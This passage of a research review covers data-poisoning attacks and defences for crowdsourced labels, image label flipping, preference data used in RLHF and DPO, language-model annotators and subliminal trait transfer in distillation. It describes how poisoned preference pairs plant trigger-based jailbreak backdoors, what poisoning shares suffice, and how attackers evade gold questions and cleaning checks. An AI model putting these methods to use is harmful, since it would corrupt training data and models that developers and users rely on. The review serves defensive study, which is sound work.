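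For a yes-or-no question, an annotator who is right with probability r, whether the true answer is yes or no, has a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). That is about 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one of the former can outvote five of the latter. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer, and an attacker who lies about every item would therefore help the team find the correct labels.

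Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed attackers who avoid this. The attackers agree with the honest workers on items where the vote is not close, which earns them a high reliability score, and lie on items where they can overturn the result. Miao and colleagues simulated the attack by adding false answers to three real collections, assuming that the attackers had seen every honest answer.

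In one dataset, workers judged whether the smile in each photograph was genuine, with about eight honest answers per picture. When attackers made up 27% of the workers, they changed nearly half of the final labels. Two attackers, each labelling 250 pictures, could change more than 10%. In a dataset of tweets with 20 honest answers each, the same share of attackers changed only about 2% of the labels. The larger number of answers per item probably explains part of the difference, but people may also agree more easily about tweets than about smiles.

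The attackers in that simulation received their items at random, but workers on some platforms can choose which items to label. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who have this choice. The attackers did not know how the team collecting the labels would combine them, so they planned against a substitute method. Chen and colleagues added five attackers to each of four datasets, had each attacker label half of the items, and tested eight ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

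| Task | Honest answers per item | Attackers' share of workers | Attackers' share of answers | Correct labels overturned, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of a text | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two products are the same | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The last column covers attacks planned against Dawid–Skene or a simpler version of it. These attacks carried over best to the other methods. The attackers were few but supplied a large share of the answers. In the product task, each attacker labelled more than 4,000 items, while the average honest worker labelled 142. A limit on how many items one person can label would have blocked the attack in this form, although an attacker could try to get around it by opening more accounts.

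The attackers also needed to see other workers' answers. In a further test, they could see these answers for only 30% of the items, labelled only those items, and overturned less than 2% of the correct labels in each collection. Hiding workers' answers from each other is therefore a useful precaution that takes little effort.

Other defences look for cooperation between annotators or limit the influence of any small group. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* proposes identifying attackers from how annotators' answers vary together. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied numerical ratings rather than class labels. One of their defences splits the workers into groups, averages each group's ratings, and takes the median of the averages. If three groups average 20, 22 and 90, the result is 22, whereas the mean would be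 44. They report that this defence substantially reduced the errors their attacks caused.

### Known-answer questions

Teams often mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, into the annotation work and reject annotators who get too many wrong. This works well against people who answer at random, but an attacker may need to lie only occasionally. Someone who lies on 2% of items has an 82% chance of getting through ten gold questions without lying. If the team allows one mistake, the chance of passing is 98%.

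Chen and colleagues tested their attackers on ten gold questions. In two of the four collections, the attackers scored higher than the honest workers (87% against 80%, and 91% against 79%). In the other two, they scored about nine percentage points lower, or roughly one question in ten. A pass mark strict enough to exclude the attackers would also exclude many honest workers.

Attackers can also learn to recognise gold questions. Writing and checking these questions takes effort, so teams tend to reuse a small set. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool information about the questions they see and warns them when one is probably a test. The plug-in still worked when gold questions were randomised in various ways. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did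 not neglect the others, so the quality of their work improved. Malicious workers could use the same warnings to answer the gold questions correctly and give false labels elsewhere.

### Removing false labels before training

A team can also search the finished dataset for suspicious labels, delete those examples and train on the rest. Dey and Islam tested several ways of doing this against FLIP. They used the original attack, which turns trucks into deer, and three others, including one that turns dogs into cats.

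Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE, a method that trains a model on the suspect labels and then looks for unusual examples in that model's representations of the pictures. Dey and Islam argue that these representations are a poor place to look because the model has already learned to fit the false labels. They instead represented the pictures with DINOv2, a public image model that was trained without labels and had never seen the attacker's labels.

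They demonstrated the difference with a simple check that finds a picture's 20 most similar neighbours and counts how many have a different label. For the dog attack, they measured how often a randomly chosen false label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. The rate was 55% with the poisoned model's representations, barely better than guessing, and 97% with DINOv2's. A model of the same design trained on correct labels reached 99.5%, so the false labels, not the type of model, caused the poisoned model's poor result.

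Their best method compared each picture with the average picture of every class. The table shows the results for a new model trained without the suspicious examples.

| Attack | Method | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Confident learning | 2,981 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
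| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Confident learning | 2,728 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a model trained on correct labels classifies about 6% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, so only part of the 24.3% is due to what remains of the attack. SPECTRE stopped the truck attack but removed a fifth of the dataset. Including the final training run, comparing class averages took 8% longer than training once, while SPECTRE took twice as long as training once because it needs a trained model before it can start.

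Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find unintentional labeling errors, did badly here. In the dog attack, it ranked false labels above correct ones slightly more often than ranking by class averages did, yet it left far more of the backdoor in place. The usual detection score covers the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked examples are deleted, so a team that chose its method by that score could easily pick the worse one.

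### Attackers who know the check

Dey and Islam then let the attacker avoid labels that a particular check would flag. In the dog attack, the class-average check found only 1.4% of the false labels designed to evade it, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of the same labels. Within the same limit on suspicion, an attacker could place 579 false labels that escaped the class-average check but only five that escaped the neighbour check.

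However, avoiding suspicious labels weakened the attack. The backdoor then worked on less than about 30% of the dogs with the trigger, even if the team deleted nothing. Deleting suspicious examples lowered this by another four or five percentage points, with little difference between the checks. These attackers only chose among flips that FLIP had already designed. An attacker who reran the whole optimisation to account for the check might do better.

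The number of false labels that can evade cleaning depends on the classes. Dey and Islam counted how many pictures an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with those of most neighbouring pictures. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. A team with some trusted labels can make this count for every pair of classes before any attack happens. A count of zero suggests that cleaning will work, but Dey and Islam tested only one pair with that count.

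All of these cleaning results come from one dataset and one type of model. DINOv2 represents CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles so well that comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours in that representation classifies 96.3% of them correctly. It might group medical scans or satellite photographs much less reliably, and the checks would then have little useful information to work with.

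## Experiments with corrupted human preference judgements

Chatbot developers also use preference data to train models to be more helpful or less harmful. To create this data, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then picks the better answer. Reversing a choice is as easy as changing a class label, but harder to spot because reasonable people often disagree about which answer is better.

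### How choices become scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

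Suppose 100 annotators compare a polite refusal (A) with a harmful answer (B), and 80 of them choose the refusal. The best-fitting gap between their reward scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. An attacker then reverses some of the 80 choices for A.

| Choices reversed | For A | For B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |

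The attacker has to reverse more than 30 choices before the harmful answer scores higher, but a backdoor can require far fewer. If a trigger appears in only five of 1,000 similar comparisons and the harmful answer wins all five, the dataset contains no contrary evidence about prompts with the trigger. The reward model can then learn to prefer harmful answers to those prompts and keep a score gap of 1.39 for the rest.

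The reward model usually learns from many different pairs of answers, each judged once, and has to generalise to new answers. Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of the same pair.

### Two ways to train on preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which tries to maximise the average of

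r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. A simpler method, best-of-N, has the language model write N answers to each prompt and trains it on the one with the highest score.

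Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses β log(π/π₀) as the score and puts it straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Every pair therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A reversed pair pushes the language model itself in the wrong direction. In RLHF, the same pair has to change the reward model first, and the reward model then has to score the language model's new answers wrongly.

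### Recent attacks on both methods

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attacker could add the trigger to some preference pairs and reverse the choices, and could also poison the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate sample answers.

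On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. A smaller share may be enough in other settings, since *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs planted a backdoor through DPO. By contrast, poisoning 5% of the pairs used to train a reward model had almost no effect by itself.

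Poisoned fine-tuning examples planted a strong backdoor, and clean DPO or PPO training afterwards reduced its success rate to almost zero without removing it. Poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples (about 22) along with 1% of the DPO pairs gave a success rate of 100%. Poisoning both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model's data also worked on the larger models, though the smallest one was resistant. A team that tests each dataset separately could therefore miss an attack that spans both.

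The attacks combined in this way when they used the same trigger. When two attackers chose different triggers, each trigger had its own effect. If both were present, the trigger from the later stage dominated.

A model can also learn a corrupted preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained using DPO with 10% poisoned pairs learned to favour the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a model for making one answer more likely than another, which the model can do without making either answer likely.

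### Feedback from users and rating sites

Some developers also train on the ratings that ordinary users give to a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker prompts the model in a way that sometimes produces a false statement, and votes for that statement when it appears. Most tests used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO, a training method that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

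With 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 2,000, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. When the questions were open-ended, and so did not show the model the false claim, it went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

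The attack was more successful with computer code. After training on only 200 poisoned examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact. They also tested DPO and describe its effects as comparable to those of KTO, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers.

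Preferences can also come from public rating sites, as in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers them from Reddit votes. Its training set has 349,000 pairs from 39,000 prompts, or about nine pairs per prompt, so a group that voted one reply up or down could change several pairs at once. Researchers have poisoned this dataset after it was collected, but those experiments do not show how easily someone could poison it by manipulating Reddit votes.

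### Three early attacks on reward models

Three studies gave the attacker different kinds of control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RankPoison, an attack that only reverses rankings. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add new pairs, including the text of the answers, to a public dataset.

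| | Annotator's backdoor | RankPoison | Added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful answers when a trigger appears | Longer answers, which cost more to produce | Praise or criticism of a chosen company or group |
| Language models | LLaMA-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Mainly LLaMA, 7 billion | FLAN-T5, 11 billion |
| Share of preference data | 0.5% to 10% | Mainly 5% | 1% or 4.6% |
| Effect on the reward model | Strong at 0.5% | Moderate at 5% | Strong at both shares |
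| Effect on the final model | Appears at about 5% | Clear at 5% | Succeeds in 18 of 24 cases |
| Side effects | Little change without the trigger | More harmful answers | Target sometimes appears in almost every answer |

Rando and Tramèr measured the reward model's accuracy by how often it scored the safer of two answers higher. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same. But the language model trained with PPO did not show the backdoor until the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

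RankPoison selects pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer than the preferred one and reversing the choice should do little damage to safety training. Reversing 5% of the main dataset's roughly 330,000 pairs, or about 16,500, lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens and produced a longer answer than the clean model's for 73% of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Reversing randomly chosen pairs with a longer rejected answer lengthened answers less but raised the harmful share to 13.7%.

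Wang and colleagues also tried to make the longer answers depend on a common word in the question. This was less precise than the first study's backdoor. Answers were longer than the clean model's for 70% of questions with the word and 54% of those without it.

In the third study, the attacker chose one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, and tried to make the model mention it favourably or unfavourably. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if such mentions increased during training and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Favourable mentions were easier to produce, and in ten of the 12 tests they appeared in at least 95% of answers. Users would notice an attack this strong, because the model would name a soft drink even in answers to unrelated questions.

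### Why the final model is harder to change

A reward model only scores the answers that the language model writes. If the language model never writes a harmful answer, PPO cannot reinforce one, even if the reward model would have scored it highly.

In their best-of-N experiments, Baumgärtner and colleagues had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. Their attack always succeeded when more than 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers already mentioned the target in the desired way. At that rate, the chance that a batch of 32 contains at least one such answer is about 82%. If only 0.1% of answers mentioned the target, the chance would be about 3%.

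In that study, the attacker's answers were also added to the fine-tuning data, where they made up 5.1% of the examples for one dataset and 2.3% for the other. The 1% and 4.6% in the table are therefore not the shares that an attack on the reward model alone would need. The same mechanism probably explains why Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison both stages to get a backdoor through PPO. The poisoned fine-tuning examples enabled the model to give the harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model then gave those answers high scores.

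### Share or number of poisoned examples

Most of these experiments kept the dataset the same size and varied only how much of it was poisoned, so they do not show whether an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed share of the judgements or a fixed number. Larger datasets make the attacker's work harder only if the attack needs a fixed share.

Hillel and colleagues varied both. In their multiple-choice tests, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose fake financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. The researchers suggest that the number matters because poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects does little to push it back. The open-ended tests do not support this pattern, since 100 examples would have had little effect there.

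Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion. When they ran PPO twice on data with 3% poison, the model saw more poisoned prompts than it would in one pass over data with 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But repeating examples is different from adding new ones, so the test does not settle the question.

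The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models produce useless output. The attack worked reliably with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

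This result may not apply to preference data. In pretraining, the attacker supplies the exact text that the model learns to reproduce, whereas reversing a preference only changes which of two answers is labelled as better. Clean pretraining text also doesn't show the model how to respond to the trigger, but clean safety data repeatedly train it to refuse harmful requests and so work against a backdoor that removes refusals. More clean data might therefore weaken that backdoor even if it would not weaken one that produces gibberish.

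Attacks can also work with smaller shares of reversed choices than those reported so far. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a poisoned dataset and finds another that would produce the same reward model with fewer reversed choices.

### Are the attacks realistic?

The early experiments arguably gave attackers too much access. Wang and colleagues object that annotators usually rank answers without writing the prompts, and that an unusual trigger word would be easy to find. However, in the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers for each item. RankPoison's designers acknowledge a different weakness in their method, which is that the attacker needs to see the whole dataset to choose the best pairs. An attacker needs less inside knowledge to add pairs to a public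 dataset, and none to vote on a chatbot's answers.

Careful curation might also catch the poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked for hostile labels, and conceded that an attacker might find it impractical to control 5% of the data. But a reviewer cannot simply remove harmful prompts and answers from a safety dataset, because the model needs them to learn what to avoid. The answers added in the third study would also be hard to find, because a language model wrote them to resemble the originals and they contained no unusual trigger.

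The objection that the models were small is harder to answer. The newer experiments used more recent models, but none larger than the 13-billion-parameter models of 2023, and commercial systems may have safeguards that researchers cannot test. Within this range, larger models were not consistently more resistant. Rando and Tramèr found that their two models became vulnerable at about the same share of corrupted data, and in the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the model that resisted was the smallest.

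### Why dishonest annotators are hard to identify

Honest annotators often disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes this to difficult questions, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. Rando and Tramèr's smaller clean reward model matched the human choice in only 73% of test pairs, which they considered a very strong result for that dataset.

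Suppose a team has such a reward model and uses it to look for false choices. It disagrees with 27% of honest choices and, since a reversal turns agreement into disagreement, with 73% of reversed ones. If attackers have reversed 5% of the dataset, the model disagrees with

0.95 × 0.27 + 0.05 × 0.73 = 0.293

of the recorded choices. Deleting all of these would remove 29% of the data. About seven in every eight deleted choices would be honest, and more than a quarter of the reversed ones would remain.

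Checking annotators rather than individual choices works better against attackers who reverse many of their choices. An honest annotator who judges 200 pairs will disagree with the reward model about 54 times, while an attacker who reverses every choice will disagree about 146 times. An attacker who reverses only ten choices will disagree about 59 times, which is well within the normal range. However, attackers who reverse only 5% of their choices would have to do a tenth of all the annotation work to corrupt 0.5% of the dataset.

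An annotator who disagrees unusually often may be sincere. People from a different culture may have different ideas about what is rude or harmful, and removing them would bias the dataset towards the majority, as would majority voting.

### Defences for preference data

Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted worst. The poisoned model's answers were then longer than the clean model's for 65% of prompts, down from 73%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter had removed useful safety examples along with some of the poison. Detection has also worked poorly for image-generation models. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

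Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources, a defence that does not require finding the poisoned pairs. They used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers, and it seldom picked the attacker's preferred ones until these made up most of the choices. They did not train the language model further on the clean reward model's selections, so the long-term benefit is uncertain. This defence would fail if the same attacker could tamper with both sources.

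A round of DPO on clean preference data can also help. Sanderson and colleagues ran one between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. It largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later PPO stage did not restore it. A developer can also avoid preference data altogether for tasks with answers that software can check, such as arithmetic, but this would not work for judging whether an answer is polite.

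Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage that any reversed pair could do. They study a simplified language model that represents each answer as a list of numbers. Let v be the difference between the lists for the preferred and rejected answers, and z the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. The pair contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the model. After a reversal, it contributes βσ(z)v. The reversal therefore changes the contribution by βv, which does not depend on the model's current parameters. This lets them calculate before training how much each reversal would matter, without knowing which pairs are false, and then remove the pairs with the largest possible effect or give them less weight.

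Yang and colleagues tested two defences, removing reversed pairs and giving them less weight, on 160,000 pairs from the Reddit dataset with 30% of the choices reversed. They measured how far the resulting model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the largest effects, removal cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving the pairs less weight cut it to 0.064. When the attacker steered the model towards a chosen target, removal improved by only 9.3% on a simpler defence, which penalised moving away from the starting model.

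A share of 30% is far higher than in the attacks described above, and Yang and colleagues call it a severe stress test. In tests on three datasets, versions that combined their method with the penalty helped when attackers had reversed 20% to 30% of the choices. At smaller shares, losing useful data and applying the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The team also has to estimate the maximum number of reversed choices. An estimate that is too low invalidates the guarantee, while one that is too high wastes clean data. The mathematical guarantees cover only the simplified model, and the tests on more complex models are preliminary.

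A simpler precaution, which Rando and Tramèr mention but did not test, would be to have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. An attacker who wrote a prompt with a trigger would then need an accomplice to be the one ranking the answers, though the handover would make annotation slower and more expensive.

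## Experiments with models used as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, lists their roles as annotator, judge of written answers, and source of extra training examples. They can also pick the better of two chatbot answers, and a developer can train a reward model on those choices just as on human choices. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on annotating text with language models in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 did not address how to validate the labels.

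When a single model annotates a whole dataset, the same fault can affect labels throughout it, whereas many human annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

### Why more labels do not remove the error

Suppose a team collects several ratings of the same answer and averages them. If each rating's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two ratings have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n ratings has variance

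σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

When people work independently and share no bias, the correlation ρ between their errors is close to 0, and averaging 100 ratings cuts the variance to about a hundredth of that of a single rating. If the same model supplies all the ratings and ρ is 0.8, the variance never falls below 80% of that of a single rating, however often the team repeats the question.

Labelling more items does not correct a model's systematic errors. If a model labels sarcastic complaints as praise, a dataset ten times as large will contain about ten times as many of these wrong labels, and a classifier trained on it will learn the mistake more reliably.

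### Accurate labels can still mislead

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to show why the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Half the patients received a new antibiotic and half an older drug, and an annotator had to record whether each patient's notes mentioned a side effect. The true effect of the new drug was 1.0 on the scale used in the analysis.

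| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The other two had almost the same accuracy, but one made the new drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

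Yang and Wang also had eight language models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of reading lessons. All eight sets of scores showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the original human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate.

Baumann and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale, collecting 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets. They used at least five differently worded prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

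Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the test, produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, its labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for labels chosen at random.

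A dishonest researcher can also produce a false finding through the choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. A labelling contractor could skew a dataset in the same way, without changing any labels by hand, by picking a respectable model and a sensible prompt whose errors favour the desired result.

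These percentages count wrong conclusions, which are more common than the number of wrong labels suggests. In one task, the labels scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy, but the chance of a wrong conclusion, which Baumann and colleagues call the hacking risk, was 16%. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were especially likely to change. The study did not train any models on the labels, and it treated the human labels as correct after removing items on which annotators disagreed. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

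### How text inside an item can change its label

An annotating model reads the item it has to label, so anyone who writes the item can try to influence the label. They need no access to the model, the instructions or the other data. If the attack works, the team's own annotation system produces the false label, which the attacker would have to supply in a conventional label-only attack.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether a famous name in a text could affect how models label it. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 celebrities or of unknown people, and asked three recent commercial models to label details such as occupation and age. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it did not contain the information.

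When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, none of the models used the celebrity's details. When the text left the details out, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases and age group in 14.9%, but never did so for invented names. For example, it gave "entertainment" as the occupation of a Sheryl Crow described only as someone who walks and grows vegetables. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no such mistakes.

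Of these 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a reviewer who checked them against an encyclopaedia would approve nearly all of them. Warning the model that the team would remove inaccurate annotators raised the share of unsupported occupations from 17.0% to 25.7%. Offering a bonus for definite answers raised it to 29.3%.

Ratings changed too. When an applicant's profile contained only hobbies, a celebrity's name raised Gemini's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. A sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points on these thin profiles but lowered it by 0.25 points on detailed ones. An attacker could not easily predict such small and inconsistent effects, but the effects could still alter a preference dataset in which many comparisons are close.

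Ordinary words can also mislead models that judge search results. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that the presence of the search terms in a passage strongly influenced models, even when the passage had nothing to do with the search. Overall, the models agreed with human judges about as much as people agreed with each other, so the agreement figures did not reveal this weakness. The errors leaned towards "relevant", the label a web page's owner would want.

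### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that appear unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the experiment. They first instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Finally, they asked both students to name their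 favourite animal.

Cloud's team also used computer code and written reasoning as training data, and tested harmful tendencies as well as favourite animals. A filter removed references to the trait in those experiments too, but the trait still transferred because the signal was not in any word or number a reviewer would recognise. In the reproduction, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would identify the teacher's about 53% of the time.

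The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, or parameters. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. If J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. A small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

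Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher in general, even if the training data are only numbers. FLIP, the label-only attack described earlier, relies on a related fact, since it finds ordinary pictures and labels that change a model much as poisoned ones would. If the student starts from different weights, the same change Δ may have a completely different meaning in its network, and the argument no longer applies.

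*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition by training many teacher-student pairs of small models under different settings. It counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group was.

| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students |
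|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without them. One exception was a student with different starting weights and data order, which showed a rise of 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

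Subliminal learning varies greatly between models and traits. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Gemma showed a weaker effect overall, and Ministral almost none. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

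Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% when there were none. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so it is still unclear how fragile the effect is.

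Changing the data before training may help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier studies. However, Tang and colleagues created new lists that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and these retained 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models. Shuffling does not change those frequencies, so it would not be a dependable defence for such models.

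Investigating the teacher may be easier. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instructions from the data, even when students trained on those data do not pick up the trait. A developer could use it to check whether a supplier's dataset came from a teacher with hidden instructions. The developer could also choose a teacher from a different model family than the student, which would usually weaken this kind of transfer.

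### Human annotators who use language models

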